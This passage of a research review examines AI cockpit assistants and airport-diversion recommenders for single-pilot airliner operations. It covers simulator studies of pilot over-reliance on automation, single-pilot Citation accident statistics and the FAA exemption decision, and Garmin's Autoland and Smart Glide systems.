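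The project also moved from the simulator to real aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) announced the first flights with people on board, during which the system dealt with simulated emergencies. DLR's *DARWIN* page states that the flights confirmed that the system can reduce workload and improve situational awareness. Testing in real operating conditions is an advance on a desktop trial. But the claim carries less weight than a published score because it comes from one of the system's developers and doesn't include the size of the reduction or what it was compared with.

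A second project, JARVIS, has produced a cockpit assistant called AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace developed with Boeing. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots tried it in a simulator in September and October 2025. The researchers wanted to know how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, and how it affects their workload. In November, DLR was still evaluating the data (DLR, 2025).

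*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists two cockpit assistants that the HAIKU project has worked on, one to help a single pilot in an emergency and one to help a multi-pilot crew with an unexpected diversion.

HAIKU's emergency assistant deals with startle, the disruption of thought and action that can follow a sudden shock. *FOCUS* describes a prototype that first helps the pilot control stress and then helps them understand what is happening. Such a tool might make a diversion adviser more useful, since a pilot still in shock may accept the first airport on a list or fail to take in the list. Five professional pilots tried the prototype in an A320 simulator, in two scenarios designed to startle them. This small, qualitative evaluation could identify design faults but couldn't show that the assistant shortens recovery from startle, especially since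 pilots come to a simulator expecting something to go wrong.

### Assistants built on language models

*PilotBench* and *AeroCopilotBench* test language models without a pilot, so they do not show whether a pilot would ask the right question or notice a wrong answer.

*Implementation of Human - AI teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (2026) cites work by Pechlivanis and Ziakkas in which prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to an AI model, improved pilots' task success in single-pilot scenarios by 64%. The paper treats it as a skill airlines should teach.

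If success depends so heavily on wording, a pilot who asks in a hurry may get much worse help than one who has time to phrase the request carefully. Designers could reduce the problem by preparing requests in advance, so that a pilot with an engine fire only has to press a button, but that would give up some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive. A gain from better wording also does not show how a lone pilot with a model would compare with two pilots.

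### One pilot with an assistant against a crew of two

Only one of these trials reports measured scores for both lone pilots with an assistant and normal two-pilot crews. In *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*, Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues had 22 pilots each fly alone in an A320 simulator in Bordeaux, and compared their results with those of ten pilots who had flown the same scenario in pairs.

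The scenario was an arrival at Bremen, with about 50 minutes of fuel left at the start of the descent. Air traffic control told the pilot to abandon the landing because a truck was stuck on the runway. While the aircraft circled back, part of the electrical system failed and a wind shift ruled out the planned runway. The pilot had to deal with the failure and set up an approach from the other direction before the fuel ran out.

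The assistant, called Jack, could not operate the controls or talk to air traffic control. Five of the lone pilots flew without it, and another five had a version that spoke only when they asked it something. Seven had a version that offered information unprompted, by voice and through augmented-reality glasses, which could highlight the right button or show a value above the panel where the pilot had to enter it. The last five had the same version with explanations added.

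A researcher played the part of Jack, the software assistant. This is a sensible way to test an idea before building it, but a person may understand speech and context better than the finished product would. The results are probably closer to what a very good assistant could do than to what current products would achieve.

Workload on the NASA-TLX scale averaged 63 in the two-pilot crews, 73 for lone pilots who had the assistant on request, and 70 for lone pilots who had the version with explanations. The differences across the five groups were not significant (p = 0.48), but this does not show that a lone pilot with an assistant has the same workload as a pilot in a crew. Only five pilots had the version with explanations, and their results are compatible with a true workload from about 12 points lower than in a crew to 27 points higher.

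Pilots also rated their own situational awareness. Ratings were lowest among pilots flying alone without an assistant and highest among those given explanations, who averaged 22 compared with 15 in the two-pilot crews. Minaskan and colleagues report that this difference was not significant either, which is surprising because a seven-point gap is large for the spread of scores they report, and a direct comparison of the two groups would normally reach significance. The result is worth retesting with more pilots. But the pilots given explanations were also much older, averaging 48 compared with 31 in the crews, and self-ratings of awareness can be wrong.

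Another weakness of the two-pilot results is that they came from a previous project, as Minaskan, Pagani and colleagues explain in *A Study of Human-Machine Teaming For Single Pilot Operation with Augmented Reality*, which covers an earlier stage of the work with 18 lone pilots. Differences between the projects could therefore account for part of any gap between lone pilots and two-pilot crews, or hide one. Both papers rely on questionnaires, and neither reports how many mistakes the pilots made or how much fuel remained at landing, which would be better evidence of safety in this scenario.

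The earlier paper helps explain why the assistant did not lower workload. It sometimes spoke regardless of what the pilot was doing, so the pilot had to switch tasks or do two things at once. The researchers planned to make the next version fit in with the pilot's current task.

None of the cockpit trials with published workload scores found a significant reduction. NASA's cockpit tablet made no difference, and in Bordeaux average workload was, if anything, higher with an assistant than in a crew of two. The pilots at ENAC, who did not fill in a workload scale, complained of too much information. DLR's statement about the DARWIN flights, however, suggests that the assistant reduced workload. An assistant saves the pilot the work of collecting information but adds the work of reading it, listening to it and deciding whether to believe it. Some of that extra effort would probably fade with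 practice, since most of these pilots had only a briefing or a short training flight before using the assistant in an emergency.

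## Experiments in which the advice was wrong or incomplete

Most of the cockpit trials did not test pilots with bad advice. Zhang and colleagues did so in part of their experiment, using a diversion assistant with a known gap in its data. Pilots who saw its recommendations overlooked the missing fact more often than pilots who had only a table of airports. The groups were small, but older experiments on storms, icing and engine fires also suggest that bad advice can lead pilots to make mistakes.

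### Hamburg closes

The 32 pilots came from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and half had made no more than one diversion in their careers. Each worked alone at a desktop A320 simulator, with the assistant on a tablet beside it. Eight pilots used each of the assistant's four versions. The first showed the plain table, without AI. The second gave up to three recommendations. The third gave hints, which were yellow and red marks shown throughout the flight. The fourth gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The recommendations also had yellow and red marks, which showed where an airport barely met a requirement or failed it.

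Every pilot flew the same three flights in the same order. On the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. Zhang and colleagues intended this as good advice that would build some trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there.

On the second flight, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. The assistant recommended Casablanca. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected many participants to resist the advice. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with no AI. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Because almost everyone agreed with the advice anyway, the flight showed little about under-reliance.

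On the third flight, to Hamburg, the assistant proposed Hanover without any traffic data. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. If a pilot mentioned traffic, the researchers explained that Hanover was running out of room, as air traffic control would have done.

| Decision | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
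| Hanover, without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Another airport, partly or wholly because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Another airport, for other reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the flights, the researchers told all the pilots that the AI ignored anything not in the table and encouraged them to think beyond it. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still did not think of the traffic. The two who did were among the three in that group who set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

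Noticing the traffic explains only part of the gap between one pilot and six. Two pilots with no AI avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer. Three of the eight pilots with no AI did not give traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover, compared with six of the eight with recommendations. By that measure, pilots with both hints and recommendations did the same as those with no AI.

The recommendation may not have been the only cause. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and every AI version marked this in red. Pilots without the marks dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those with the marks also thought the runway was fine but found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot in the hints group said that red "doesn't look so good" and looked at Hanover partly for that reason. The red marks could explain why half of that group chose Hanover without a recommendation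 to do so.

Choosing Hanover was also a less dangerous mistake than choosing an airport with a closed runway would have been. A real crew would have had to ask air traffic control for a clearance and would probably have learned about the traffic then, though with less fuel left. The experiment measured whether pilots thought of the problem themselves, which matters most when no one else is likely to raise it.

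### How much eight pilots per group can show

Zhang and colleagues compared each AI version with the plain table using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups because it counts every possible outcome. The recommendations group and the no-AI group together had 16 pilots, seven of whom chose Hanover. If the version made no difference, any seven of the 16 could have chosen it, which gives 11,440 possible sets.

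The observed result puts six of the seven in the recommendations group and one in the other. There are 28 ways to choose six pilots from eight and eight ways to choose one from eight, so 28 × 8 = 224 sets match it. Another eight sets put all seven in the recommendations group, which would be an even stronger result. The probability of a gap at least this wide is therefore

(224 + 8) ÷ 11,440 = 0.020.

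This test is one-sided, so it counts only results in the direction the researchers had predicted. A two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.041. The researchers also made three such comparisons, one for each AI version, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. A standard correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, to about 0.017, and the one-sided p-value is slightly above that.

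Pilots who received recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover without considering traffic, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large. It is reasonable to think the recommendations had some effect, because the pilots' spoken reasoning fits the result.

The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is weaker. The hints group (p = 0.14) and the group given both hints and recommendations (p = 0.28) did not differ significantly from the pilots with no AI, but they did not clearly differ from the recommendations group either. A gap of six against four or wider would arise by chance about 30% of the time, and a gap of six against three or wider about 16% of the time.

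The experiment included no two-pilot crews, so it cannot show whether a second pilot would have thought of the traffic. It also included only one flight with a serious gap in the advice, and a different gap might have been easier or harder to spot.

### Time saved, and when

A recommendation that saved time in an emergency might be worth some risk of over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues measured the time from opening the assistant, or switching it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport.

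After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with every AI version than with the plain table. On average, they were 85 seconds faster with recommendations (p = 0.066), 99 seconds faster with hints (p = 0.025) and 119 seconds faster with both (p = 0.006). The gain from recommendations alone narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level.

In the medical emergency, no version was significantly faster than the plain table. Pilots in a hurry mostly checked the nearest airport, which the table already listed first. Those with both hints and recommendations decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.073). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without such a plan had to check the recommendation first.

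After Hamburg closed, pilots were under no time pressure, and decision times did not differ between versions (p = 0.66). The pilots who missed the traffic were therefore not rushing, and more time might not have helped them.

The gains with hints partly reflect pilots studying the surrounding airports before the emergency, when they were not being timed. That is a good use of a quiet cruise, but the simulated flights began only a couple of minutes before each emergency. A pilot alone for two hours might not keep looking at the display.

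### Starting from the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute over-reliance to pilots reasoning backwards from the recommendation. Pilots can check a proposed airport quickly, but they find only the problems the display shows or that they think to look for, and there was nothing wrong with Hanover itself.

In the medical emergency, pilots who received recommendations tended to start with Casablanca and check it, while many of those who received hints started with their own plan. The difference was less clear on the other flights. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier assessment of the airports was out of date. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing rather than for the destination becoming unavailable.

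A much older experiment recorded this kind of reasoning in more detail. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 American airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Each pilot worked alone at a two-screen computer, with no aircraft to fly. Ten sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the time and fuel. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all of these tools and also saw a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

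On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. This eastern route went through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch their own routes chose it, compared with three of those who could ask the computer for a route and four of those who saw the suggestion automatically. Layton and colleagues did not report a significance test, but a difference at least as large as four versus one, in that direction, would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

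The pilots who accepted the poor suggestion still considered alternatives. Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only sketched. Several drew a better route to the west but rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the computer's route and examined it less critically. One of them later said he would prefer the western route.

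The number of alternatives a pilot opens may be a poor measure of over-reliance, because these pilots explored more than the others and still chose the suggested route more often. A tool that showed the two routes side by side, with the storms near each, might have helped them more than a reminder to look at alternatives.

On an earlier flight, sketching a route without the computer's help had made pilots more careful. To draw a path round the northern edge of a storm, they had to zoom in, choose each leg and decide how soon to turn back towards the destination. Many considered that the storm might move and gave it more room. Only two of these ten pilots took the route that the computer would have suggested, compared with 18 of the 20 who had its help. All of the routes were acceptable in that case, but the same care would have been useful near San Antonio.

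Some pilots who sketched routes without computer help also chose poorly. On a flight with headwinds to the south, four of the ten went south anyway, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Only one of the 20 pilots with computer help made that choice. Near San Antonio, one pilot sketched a route all the way around the storms that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Another chose the poor eastern route on his own, picking one leg at a time and never comparing the two directions as a whole.

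### Advice that contradicts the instruments

In the Hamburg and San Antonio cases, pilots had to think of a factor that the computer did not take into account. An easier test gives pilots a false message while the correct information is in front of them. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports such a test with pilots of modern airliners. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

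During one flight, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without other evidence.

Pilots train to act promptly on a fire warning, and a large airliner can usually fly safely with one engine shut down, so shutting down an engine in response was not reckless. But it shows that pilots may not act as they believe they should. Mosier and colleagues also found that the pilots tended to "remember" signs that had not been present when they described their decisions. This weakens any study that relies on pilots' own accounts of what they checked.

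The researchers also tried making pilots accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had tried to make them so, checked more and made fewer errors. That comparison came from a later analysis, and those pilots may simply be more careful, so it does not show that an airline could get the same result by telling its pilots to be responsible.

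*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a laboratory study of 80 students that compared work with and without automation, which the pilot experiment did not do. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

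The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also recommended six responses that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of these recommendations.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On the 88 events the aid handled correctly, it raised their success rate from 82% to 94%. On the 12 it missed or got wrong, their success rate was 47%, compared with 99% for students without it. At these rates, the gain would disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five. That estimate assumes that students would treat a worse aid in the same way and that all errors are equally serious, which would not be true in a cockpit.

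The students underestimated the aid's reliability: they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on it too much in practice, so correcting users' beliefs about reliability may not be enough to make them check the advice.

In a further study, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which of two engines had failed. The students learned how reliable each source was and then chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people make these errors mainly because they do not look at the other information, rather than because they see it and discount it.

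The students had no other tasks and received exact reliability figures, so their choice was much easier than a pilot's would be. But if the explanation is right, a diversion assistant should show contrary evidence, such as a new runway report, next to its recommendation. This would not have helped with Hanover, because the assistant had no contrary evidence to show.

### Would a second person catch it?

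Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a colleague would look when one person failed to, in a study published in 2000. According to Skitka, the study used the same computer task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and operated the controls. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve.

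Pairs did no better than students working alone. Across the whole study, participants missed an average of 1.9 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.3 of the six wrong recommendations (54%).

If two people each had a 54% chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, checked it independently, and could each stop it, both would accept it only 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the study should have detected a fall of that size. The second student therefore did not act as an independent check, perhaps because each student relied on the other or because both relied on the aid.

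This is relevant to the argument about crew size, but it is weak evidence that a second pilot adds nothing. The students had no training as a crew. Airline pilots learn to divide tasks, state what they see and challenge each other, and the pilot monitoring does not normally do arithmetic throughout the flight. NASA ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots and found that crews of two also made these errors. But the study included no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether crews made fewer of them.

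The finding fits the A350 experiment, in which a returning captain at first accepted his colleague's plan to fly to a closed airport. Two pilots reading the same recommendation on the same screen may make the same mistake. A safety case would need evidence from trained crews to either count the second pilot as a separate check on the software or assume that the second pilot makes no difference.

### What pilots wanted from the assistant

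In interviews after the Hamburg flight, 30 of the 32 pilots told Zhang and colleagues that the assistant's greatest benefit was a quick overview of the information. This was true even of the version with no AI. Pilots at some airlines fill in a similar table by hand as part of FOR-DEC, drawing on several sources. One pilot said that a thorough comparison can take longer than the fuel allows, so pilots under pressure fall back on gut feeling.

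Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or saw no benefit. One pilot who had used both hints and recommendations worried about thinking "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Another expected that forming an opinion and also checking the computer's answer could take "ages". Others saw no threat to their authority because questioning the system is part of their job. Four thought AI could correct human mistakes, for example by pointing out a good airport the pilot did not know.

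All the pilots accepted the coloured hints, but seven stressed that the colours had to make sense, and marking a slightly wet runway red did not. Six pilots found the table overwhelming. Suggestions for reducing the clutter included hiding very poor options and showing only weather that might cause a problem.

Pilots asked more about what the AI's numbers meant than about how it worked. Seventeen wanted to know what it took into account: whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping distance allowed for the failure. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. Clear labels could answer most of these questions and would also make it easier to notice what the software had left out.

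### Which remedies have evidence behind them

An experiment on icing gives some support for replacing instructions with information. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave the action to take. The aid represented the concept of a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as measuring the effect of ice on the aircraft's performance and control in real time.

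Accurate information from either a status display or a command display improved the pilots' handling of icing. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Unlike most of the diversion studies, this study varied the accuracy of the advice for the same pilots, so its results can separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. But pilots have little time to check advice during an icing encounter, so the result may not apply to choosing an airport. In the Hamburg case, hints without recommendations led to four over-reliant choices instead of six, but the difference was too small to confirm that they reduce over-reliance. The red mark on Berlin also shows that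 a hint can mislead pilots.

Another remedy is to withhold the recommendation until the pilot has made a choice. Several pilots in the Hamburg study proposed this. One compared it to a captain who asks for the first officer's view before giving their own: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy". Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which such delays reduced over-reliance, but users disliked them and had no help while making their first choice. Most of that research used simple tasks and non-experts.

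Delaying the recommendation would suit the Hamburg closure, where the pilots had time, but could do more harm than good with a patient in cardiac arrest. It would also not settle how pilots respond when the assistant disagrees with them. For example, a pilot who had chosen Berlin because it was closer, without considering traffic, might switch to Hanover on seeing the recommendation. Hints during the cruise may achieve some of the same effect without a delay, since pilots who already had an emergency plan could treat the recommendation as a second opinion.

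Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer offer the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to compare them. For a diversion, the computer might show the nearest suitable airport, the one with the best medical care and the one most convenient for the airline, without picking one as best overall. They warn that pilots may still fixate on the options shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

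In the study of students and pairs, those who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 after ordinary instruction. Telling students that they must verify every recommendation was less effective (3.3), and adding the word "Verify" to each message made no significant difference. Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong recommendations, and the training did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed. Skitka tested the students straight after the training, so the benefit might fade over time.

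Confidence figures could direct a pilot's attention to doubtful advice. Zhang and colleagues consider them more promising than explanations, which often make people trust a system whether or not it is right. But a model can be wrong with high confidence. In NASA's ground experiment, pilots who saw a confidence percentage checked the underlying data less often, which helps only if the percentage is accurate.

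A confidence score also reflects only the factors the software has considered, so a high score for Hanover might have made pilots even less likely to think of the traffic. The display could instead list traffic as unchecked. This would be more specific than the general warning the pilots received before the experiment, which most of those with recommendations did not apply when Hamburg closed.

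## The record of aircraft already flown by one pilot

Simulator studies include too few flights to measure how often a lone pilot crashes. Accident records cover far more flying, because many small jets and turboprops may legally fly with one pilot. Air Facts Journal argues that light jets give the only real view of the risk, since they fly with either one pilot or two, whereas most smaller aircraft nearly always fly with one. Some figures suggest that solo flying is more dangerous, but they do not show how much of the extra danger comes from having only one pilot.

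### The Citation exemptions

Some of Cessna's early Citation business jets meet Part 23 of the American regulations, the standard for smaller aircraft, and may fly with one pilot if they carry certain extra equipment. Others meet Part 25, which also covers airliners, and need two pilots.

In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna the first exemption that let one pilot fly a Part 25 Citation. When commenters raised safety concerns, the agency replied that no data specifically showed that the Part 23 version flown by one pilot was less safe than the Part 25 version flown by two. It also expected the exemption to produce data that would help it decide whether to change the general rule. Later it gave similar exemptions to training providers, which trained and checked pilots and then endorsed their logbooks for single-pilot flying.

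The FAA ended this arrangement in a September 2026 notice. The arrangement covered roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026). In 2024 the agency had learned that some companies were training pilots under other companies' exemptions. Its review then found incomplete records, training in ground devices that should have taken place in flight, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. The FAA rescinded or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 holders that trained pilots under Part 61, the general rules on pilot certification, because they had broken the conditions or had not answered its requests for information.

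The agency also cited two recent crashes, though investigators have not determined the cause of either. In May 2025 a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. An examiner had given its pilot an improper check six months earlier. In December 2025 another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing all seven on board. Ryan (2026) reports in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that the pilot's son was also a pilot but was not qualified to act as second in command. Someone compiling accident statistics could plausibly record that flight as having either one pilot or two.

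### What the doubled accident rate compares

The FAA also reviewed 18 years of Citation accidents. Part 25 Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of Part 23 Citations flown by one pilot, a group that includes the Mustang and CitationJet families. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison cannot show whether a second pilot would have prevented any accidents, and it does not answer the 1984 question about one pilot versus two.

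The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, seems to have described the figure differently in October. *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), in the trade magazine AIN, paraphrases him as saying that Citations flying under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations. The notice contains no such comparison.

The rate is also per aircraft rather than per flight hour. Suppose one fleet of 500 jets has 20 accidents and another of the same size has 10. The first fleet's rate per aircraft is twice as high. But if it flew twice as many hours, the two fleets would have the same hourly rate, and if it flew half as many, its hourly rate would be four times as high. The FAA also had to assume how many pilots were on board in some cases. It calls its assumptions conservative, but outsiders cannot check them without the data.

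The result has some bearing on the narrower question of whether a cockpit designed for two pilots is as safe for one pilot as a cockpit approved for one. Extended minimum-crew operations would raise the same question in airliners. But the Part 25 Citations are older jets, and some of their pilots had received poor training or improper checks. Either the jets' age or these problems with training and checks could explain the gap.

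The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and Citation Jet Pilots, a group that represents the aircraft's pilots, have challenged the decision. Citation Jet Pilots filed freedom-of-information requests for the data. Ryan (2026) reports in *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* that on 29 September the two groups asked for a joint working group and a pause of at least 90 days for operators who had followed the rules. Their members benefit from flying without a second pilot, but the request for data is reasonable.

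Bedford told an NBAA convention in October that the FAA would consider alternatives if they were at least as safe as the normal rule. The NBAA proposed combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. Bedford thought the idea deserved a closer look. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA had announced no policy change or timetable. AIN reported on 28 October that talks were continuing.

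### The same jets with one pilot and with two

A fairer comparison would use the same models with different crews. AIN's *Accident Analysis* (2015) comes closest. It covers 107 accidents worldwide between 1977 and 2014, all in business jets eligible for single-pilot approval.

| | One pilot | Two pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 40 | 67 |
| Fatal accidents | 20 (50%) | 30 (45%) |
| Deaths | 58 | 102 |
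| Runway excursions on landing | 12 | 26 |

The figures do not include how much flying each kind of crew did, so they cannot support AIN's conclusion that a second pilot brings only a slight safety advantage, or the opposite one. If lone pilots flew 37% of the hours, the two accident rates would be about equal. If they flew 20%, their rate would be 2.4 times that of two-pilot crews, and if they flew half, it would be 40% lower. The number of landings may be a better measure than hours, because more than a third of the accidents were runway excursions.

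The percentages of accidents that were fatal measure how severe the accidents were once they happened. In samples this small, a gap between 50% and 45% would arise by chance more than half the time. A second pilot might also prevent milder accidents more often than severe ones, which would raise the percentage of fatal accidents among the two-pilot accidents that remain.

The fatality figures also probably contain a counting mistake. AIN reports that only four of the 39 two-pilot accidents in jets registered outside the United States were fatal. That leaves 26 fatal accidents among the 28 involving American jets, or 93%, compared with 10% elsewhere, a difference that is hard to believe.

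Business Jet Traveler's *Are Two Pilots Safer Than One?* repeats the finding of nearly equal shares. It also states that for a few aircraft models, a second pilot does not lower the accident rate, but it gives no rates for those models.

Raw counts can mislead in the other direction too. An NBAA safety subcommittee found that about 2,013 of 7,457 accidents (27%) involved a crew of one, a number one committee member called "huge" (AIN (2018)). But we can't tell whether 27% is high or low without knowing what share of the flying had one pilot. The subcommittee also found many accidents misclassified in the databases it used.

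### Owners, employees and the flights they choose

Accident rates per flight hour are available by type of aircraft, but not by number of pilots on board. AIN's *Single-pilot ops targeted by regulators* (2010) reports figures from the safety consultancy Robert E. Breiling and Associates, in which turbine aircraft certified for one pilot had 3.4 times the accident rate of those that require two, and 13 times the fatal accident rate. Some of the aircraft certified for one pilot would have been flown by two.

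Pilot experience could account for much of this. Breiling also found that non-professional pilots had four times the accident rate of corporate flight departments. If non-professionals flew a hypothetical 80% of the hours in the single-pilot group and none in the other, and crew size made no difference, the expected gap would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, the same as the overall figure. The fourfold gap may itself be partly due to crew size, since corporate departments often fly with two pilots. The example shows only that the overall gap could arise even if a second pilot made no difference. The 13-fold gap in fatal accidents is harder to explain this way unless non-professionals also have a far higher fatal accident rate.

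Breiling also compared individual models. The Citation II, which many owners flew alone, had 1.6 accidents per 100,000 hours in the first half of the 2000s. Two competing jets that always need two pilots had lower rates, 0.74 for the Beechjet 400A and 0.19 for the Learjet 31A. Breiling attributes the Citation's record to single-pilot flying, but used Citation IIs were selling for under $1 million by 2010, which brought in less experienced owners. The Beechjet's rate was also about four times the Learjet's, so rates can differ widely between models with the same crew size.

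Training rules also changed in November 2012. Until then, pilots of single-pilot jets needed roughly the same review every two years as pilots of propeller aircraft, while pilots of two-pilot jets needed yearly checks. AIN saw no marked change in the balance of accidents between single-pilot and two-pilot jets in the two years after the rules converged, but that is a short period for such rare events.

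*Accident-precipitating factors for crashes* (2015), a study of privately operated turbine aircraft published in *Accident Analysis and Prevention*, found that the accident rate had halved over the study period. It attributed part of the fall to a sixfold increase in the share of single-engine aircraft, which had fewer accidents than multi-engine aircraft.

Pilots also choose when to fly alone. One Citation II owner told AIN that he takes a second pilot when the flight is long, the weather is bad or the airspace is congested. If many owners do the same, two-pilot crews get the harder flights, and a simple comparison with single-pilot flights will understate the benefit of a second pilot. Many corporate departments send pilots out alone only on maintenance or repositioning flights. Those flights carry no passengers, which keeps deaths down regardless of the accident rate.

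Air Facts Journal reports that insurance for light jets flown by a single pilot became very expensive, and sometimes unobtainable, especially for owners. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, so their prices are some evidence of it, but those prices also reflect the owner's experience.

These differences limit what we can infer about airliners from the record. A lone airline pilot would be a professional with regular training, replacing a crew of two such professionals, so an owner who flies a second-hand jet at weekends is a poor stand-in. The simulator comparisons avoided this problem by using airline pilots in every arrangement.

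Individual accidents can still reveal hazards. In a British case described by AIN, a Citation 525 with one pilot was nearing 43,000 feet when its speed fell to about 128 knots, then by another 10 knots over the next 50 seconds. The pilot then checked the weather forecast on a tablet, and the jet pitched down and rolled through five complete turns. The pilot regained control, but the aircraft stalled again and the recovery damaged its wings. In a crew of two, one pilot could have watched the speed while the other read the forecast. A diversion adviser on a tablet would distract a lone pilot in the same way.

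### Two systems already in service

Garmin, an American avionics company, makes two products that choose a landing site in an emergency. Emergency Autoland takes control and lands the aircraft without letting anyone choose the site, so it is not a recommender, although it also has to rank possible sites. Smart Glide is for single-engine aircraft that lose power. It proposes an airport, but the pilot can pick another and has to make the landing.

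Autoland considers only airports that have a GPS approach with both lateral and vertical guidance and a runway long and wide enough for the aircraft, according to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*. It weights factors such as fuel, weather, terrain, airspace and whether the airport has a control tower. It then ranks the options and picks the top one in less than a second, according to Twin & Turbine. Garmin's test pilots vetted the weights and the resulting choices. This is a sensible check, though the software could reproduce any gaps in those pilots' judgment.

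The weather information comes over datalinks, not from the aircraft's own radar. For an airport more than 20 minutes away, the software projects the weather forward. If it predicts a storm over the runway on arrival, it can choose another airport or circle until the storm passes. It keeps reviewing its choice until the final approach fix, where the last part of the approach begins, and then locks it (Twin & Turbine, 2019).

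Smart Glide first estimates which airports the aircraft can reach without power. Aviation Consumer explains that the system gives priority to airports with a suitable runway surface and reasonable visibility and cloud. It ranks an airport lower if it is private, has poor weather, or has a runway shorter than a preset length. Weather counts only if the aircraft has a compatible receiver and the airport has weather reporting. The display then lists the alternatives within range. A compatible autopilot, if fitted, holds the best gliding speed and steers towards the airport, but does not manage altitude. Two nautical miles out, the system displays a message telling the pilot to manoeuvre and land.

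An installer enters the gliding speed when fitting the software. A wrong value could affect every flight, much as a wrong flight envelope would make the whole list in NASA's planner unreliable. Aviation Consumer advises owners to check the speed against the flight manual.

Smart Glide also clears the map of weather radar images, airways and chart overlays to make room for its own information. This reduces clutter when the pilot has little time, but it also removes some information a pilot might use to notice that the proposed airport is a poor choice. An experiment could measure whether pilots check less as a result, as NASA's ground studies did with weather broadcasts and charts.

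### Autoland's first emergency

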